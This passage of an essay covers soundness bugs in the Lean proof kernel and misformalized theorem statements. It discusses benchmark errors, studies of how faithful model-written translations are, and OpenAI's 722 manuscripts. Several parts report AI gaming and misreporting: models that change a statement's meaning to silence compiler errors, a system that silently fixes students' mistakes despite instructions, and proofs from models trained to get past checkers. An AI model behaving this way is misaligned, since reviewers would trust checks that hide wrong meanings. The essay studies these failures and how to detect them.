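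Lean's kernel also runs recursive functions itself, which is convenient for proofs that are mostly calculation and keeps stored proofs short. If a theorem depends on a million steps of arithmetic, the kernel can calculate the result while checking the proof, so the steps don't have to be stored. HOL Light has to justify every step with its basic rules, but it doesn't have to store the steps either.

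In *Why don't you use dependent types?*, Paulson (2025) objects to storing proofs at all, because stored proofs are unnecessary in a system with the LCF design and waste a great deal of space. Paulson had earlier complained that Coq users look down on systems without stored proofs while relying on many tricks to keep their own proofs small.

Paulson is right that the Collatz bug shows the risk of a large kernel. It also shows why stored proofs are useful. Lean users could run the false proof through other kernels, and a current version of nanoda rejects it. Isabelle users normally can't do this. A small kernel doesn't guarantee soundness either. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* reports that versions of the HOL system, which has the LCF design that Paulson favours, have had soundness errors.

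Lean's developers have kept the large kernel and made it check more of its own work. When a user defines an inductive type, the kernel generates an induction rule and instructions for computing with it. It used to install these unchecked, but since August 2026 it has checked that they fit together, so a mistake in the code that generates them is much less likely to lead to a false theorem. The kernel also no longer computes with integers that take up more than 128 MB, unless the user raises the limit. This keeps it to sizes at which the GMP arithmetic library has had much more use.

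### Are kernels fragile, or is the design working?

Eight soundness problems in a month is a lot for a proof checker. Lean had a better reputation before 2026. Broekhoff (2025) cites an assessment that nobody had reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, although Coq had them from time to time. Lean 4 then added several extensions to the kernel. The 2026 discoveries suggest that the earlier lack of reported bugs was at least partly because few people were looking for them.

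The quick repairs are only partly reassuring. Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug an hour after Gopinathan's report, but Kumar's file had been public for three days by then, and the bug itself was older. Someone who found such a bug and kept quiet could have used it for much longer. All the people named here reported what they found, so we can't tell from these cases how many bugs others have found and kept secret.

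Probably no honest proof in a library such as Mathlib relied on Selsam's three bugs or the Collatz bug. The developers say that Selsam's bugs need deliberately constructed input, and ordinary source code couldn't trigger the Collatz bug either. Unlike most software, a kernel is also small enough for a few people with strong AI models to search thoroughly. Each repair removes a bug for good, and the same models can help write second kernels and prove them correct.

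The design works very well when the person writing a proof wants to know whether the theorem is true, and soundness bugs are then a minor worry. But one kernel is no longer enough when the proof comes from a model trained to get past the checker. A cautious user should export the proof and check it with current versions of at least two kernels that share as little code as possible, preferably including a verified one. The user should also keep the exported file so that a repaired kernel can check it again after the next bug is found.

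## Can a checked proof prove the wrong statement?

A kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, so even several sound kernels will all accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Someone still has to compare that statement with what its author meant. A misformalization is a formal statement whose meaning differs from the intended one, often because a single word or symbol is missing.

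### One theorem and two mistakes

Textbooks often give the extreme value theorem as "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares a faithful Lean version of this theorem with two faulty ones, roughly as follows:

```lean
-- as intended
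theorem evt {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry

-- a hypothesis is missing
theorem evt_missing {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry

-- the quantifiers are in the wrong order
theorem evt_swapped {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
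    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  intro y hy
  exact ⟨y, hy, le_refl (f y)⟩
```

The second version is false because the empty set is compact but has no member x at which f could reach a maximum. The English sentence also leaves out the hypothesis that K is nonempty, because mathematicians take it for granted, so a faithful translation has to add it.

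The third version is true but useless. It means only that for every y there is an x with f(x) ≥ f(y), and x = y always works. Its two-line proof is complete, and the kernel accepts it.

A mistake that makes a theorem false is easier to catch than one that makes it too easy, because nobody can prove the false theorem and somebody may disprove it. When the theorem is too easy, the prover succeeds and the mistake can go unnoticed.

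### Where a wrong meaning does harm

A mistake in the theorem's statement, or in a definition the statement uses, passes every mechanical check. Comparator doesn't help if the trusted challenge contains the mistake.

A mistake in an intermediate claim can't get a false theorem accepted. Suppose a proof sketch for the extreme value theorem uses `evt_swapped` as its main lemma, which is easy to prove but doesn't imply the theorem. If the sketch uses `evt_missing` instead, the lemma implies the theorem but can't be proved. In both cases the prover wastes work and still has to prove the original statement.

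Turing Agent always reviews the main theorem, but reviews subgoals only when they are doubtful. Before any proving starts, Chen and colleagues have an agent check the theorem's domains, assumptions, quantifiers and conclusion, and the full text of any new definitions.

### Errors in benchmarks

Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 targets listed as open in Formal Conjectures. It settled eight and also exposed a number of faulty statements, several of them through short disproofs.

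One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture for smooth four-dimensional manifolds, which are shapes that resemble ordinary four-dimensional space near every point. Roughly, the conjecture is that any such shape with the same overall structure as a four-dimensional sphere is that sphere. Textbooks require manifolds to be Hausdorff, meaning that any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. The Lean statement left out this requirement, so it also covered spaces in which some points can't be separated this way, and some of those spaces are counterexamples. Lean would therefore have accepted a disproof of the statement, but that disproof would have had no bearing on the actual conjecture.

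Moalla and colleagues name nine other faulty targets and mention more without counting them. The nine have these defects:

- **Wrong quantity (six targets).** Erdős problems 566 and 567 counted the edges of a graph where the source counts vertices. Erdős problem 507 is about the smallest triangle among a set of points, but the statement allowed negative areas and repeated corners. Three graph conjectures from a list called Written on the Wall II used the wrong property of the graph.
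- **Missing condition (one).** In the Lam–Litt conjecture, a denominator could be zero at the starting point.
- **Wrong dependence (one).** Green's problem 16 asked for one number that works for every N, although the answer depends on N.
- **Open answer (one).** Open Quantum Problem 13 let the prover choose the answer, so a solution didn't have to settle the proposed value.

Two of the eight targets h1 settled were graph conjectures from this list. It proved them only after their statements had been corrected. Most of the faulty statements have since been fixed in the collection.

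PutnamBench has also had faulty statements. One of them was for one of the two problems that h1 with GPT-5.5 at first failed to solve. After the maintainers corrected the statement, seven of eight new attempts succeeded.

These counts probably underestimate the errors, because provers mostly expose the ones that make a statement false. A statement that is accidentally too easy counts as solved and raises the score of every system tested.

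### How often are machine-written statements faithful?

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had language models translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. The statements cover algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. They had no official Lean versions to compare with, so two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded each translation from 0 to 10. A translation passed if it compiled and both models gave it at least 9.

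The best of the eight systems in the main comparison was an agent running GPT-5.2, with search tools and feedback from Lean. Lean compiled 87.2% of its translations, but only 57.7% passed. Three human reviewers read all 67 translations that compiled but failed, and at least two of the three found real errors in 54. So at least 27% of the statements that Lean accepted from this agent had the wrong meaning.

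Lean's feedback accounted for most of the agent's gain in compiling statements, but nearly half of that gain consisted of translations that failed the judges' test. The feedback contributed to these failures because a model can get rid of a compiler error by changing the statement's meaning.

Newer models do much better. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-5.2 had about 21% of its translations accepted, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached 83% with GPT-5.2 as the judge. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the two newer models' translations that had compiled, but a further review found real errors in only four of them.

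The true error rate of the newer models could be higher than this suggests. Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. The review also covered only rejected translations, but in the human audits of older systems, about 4% of accepted translations were wrong too.

Research papers are harder to translate than textbooks because they introduce their own definitions. Chen and colleagues tested Turing Agent on 143 statements from theoretical computer science, using GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nearly all of its translations compiled, but only about 57% to 62% were faithful. The models may account for some of the difference from the textbook results.

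*Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports a much smaller check, in which its first author read seven statements from research articles that a model had successfully translated into Lean. Three were unfaithful. One left a `sorry` in its central definition, another kept only one direction of an "if and only if", and the third made a probability claim trivial.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

When a paper comes with a Lean proof, readers need to know which parts of the paper Lean has checked. This can be complicated to work out, as it is for the collection of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026.

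Many of the manuscripts have no Lean proof. About 42% of the main results have one, according to the repository's own figure, cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, writing on the Xena blog in November, put the share of papers with Lean code at about 45%. Coverage varies widely by field. Chen and colleagues report complete Lean proofs for 99 of the collection's 121 problems in theoretical computer science, but Buzzard found a Lean proof in only one of the thirty number theory manuscripts he looked at, as reported in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

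One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae credits experts with spotting the error.

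None of these outlets reports whether the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean proofs. Their main results probably didn't, because with a Lean proof OpenAI would have known the result was true and could have replaced the faulty argument instead of withdrawing the paper. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. That would have been sensible, though a Lean proof of the theorem doesn't guarantee that the argument in the paper is correct.

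### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example of how a wrong written proof can lead to a correct Lean proof. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they gave ChatGPT the wrong proof and asked for a Lean version that compiles, it used the correct factorization, and Lean accepted the result.

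A model that has to produce a working Lean proof can revise the argument until Lean accepts it, and nothing requires the accepted argument to match the written one. If the written argument is wrong, the model can produce a proof that Lean accepts only by departing from it.

Hansen's team found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, because it uses a different infinite sum. The paper and the Lean code also prove different bounds on a term involving pressure, by different methods.

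The team doesn't claim that the paper is wrong, and the Lean proof rules out the worst case, a long argument for a false theorem. But a mathematician who needs the lemma with m + 4 derivatives has to check the paper's proof by hand.

Departures from the source can also be harmless, or even useful. Chen and colleagues give the example of a proof that needs a number C at least as large as two nonnegative numbers A and B. The source paper might choose the larger of the two, while the agent chooses A + B + 1 because Lean's arithmetic tactics then finish the proof more easily.

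*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that the system misrepresented 1.7% of correct steps (18 of 1,038) but 19% of incorrect ones (22 of 117), where accuracy matters most because a bad translation can hide the student's mistake. A common cause was a small slip that made the step invalid in Lean, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes don't fit because the student forgot to transpose one. The system fixed the slip to make the code compile, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

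OpenAI announced in October that it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a basic part of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, which is part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code proves only "weak existence". Such a proof shows that a sequence of approximations has a limit, but not that the limit has the required properties. The official description of the prize problem excludes such a solution unless further arguments establish those properties. If Woit is right, the Lean proof can be correct without solving that part of the problem.

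### Remedies and their limits

The most reliable remedy is to have an expert read the statement and all the definitions it uses. For *M2F* (2026), a system for formalizing whole textbooks and papers, an expert compared every theorem in the test with the source. Model reviewers only sort cases, because they may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the statements.

Experts don't always agree, though. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict in 76% to 91% of cases. One disagreement concerned a theorem that a certain map is an injective homomorphism. The Lean version states only injectivity, because the map's type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. Two of the three reviewers rejected this version and one accepted it. The source statement can also be faulty. Eighteen of the 227 textbook statements were false as printed or had lost some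 context when the researchers extracted them.

Another remedy is to test definitions on known cases. Suppose someone defines a prime as a positive whole number with no divisors except 1 and itself. This definition correctly makes 7 prime and 8 not prime, but it also makes 1 prime, a mistake that a test including 1 would catch.

Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, automate such tests. Before translating a paper's main theorem, their system, Theo, lists well-known properties of every new concept and tries to prove them from the concept's Lean definition. A failure suggests that the definition is wrong, although the prover may have missed a valid proof. Success doesn't guarantee that the definition is right, because a wrong definition can have all the listed properties.

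Theo produced checked proofs of the main theorems of seven papers and found a gap in one published proof. For five of the papers, it used some results from earlier work as axioms. Someone has to compare each of these axioms with its source too, because a proof that relies on a wrong axiom may not establish the theorem.

Trying to disprove a statement can reveal missing hypotheses, as it did with the Poincaré conjecture. It doesn't help with statements that are true but too weak. For those, it makes more sense to look for a suspiciously short proof, or to check whether the hypotheses contradict each other, which would make the theorem vacuously true.

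Two people or models can also formalize a theorem independently and then try to prove in Lean that each version implies the other. Jana and colleagues score translations this way against a reference version. Their system produced 31.14% more translations with the right meaning than the model it started from, but only 1.64% more that passed Lean's type checker.

But any two true statements are logically equivalent. Once Lean has a proof of the extreme value theorem, it can derive `evt` from `evt_swapped` without using `evt_swapped`. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked that each proof used the other statement. Their program confirmed 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations as equivalent. It couldn't confirm the other 70, either because the meanings differed or because it didn't find a proof. Even a confirmed pair may share a mistake, for example if both translations omit the Hausdorff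 condition.

Model judges are the cheapest option, and they were fairly good at recognizing faithful statements. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, human reviewers agreed with about 96% of the judges' acceptances, but with only 77% to 81% of their rejections. Adding a second judge helped little, since Gemini accepted 98.7% of the translations GPT-5.2 had accepted. GPT-5.2 also wrongly rejected many translations by newer models, which shows that judges need replacing as models improve.

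Theo uses its judges more carefully. It first removes the comments from the Lean code, because a comment may describe what the code was supposed to mean. Two different models then each compare the code directly with the original statement. In a separate check, each model translates the code back into English without seeing the original, then compares the two English versions. Theo rejects the translation if there is a single confirmed discrepancy.

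Bastounis and colleagues point out that the translation back may be unfaithful too. They also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it doesn't show how often a good one will make mistakes on real papers.
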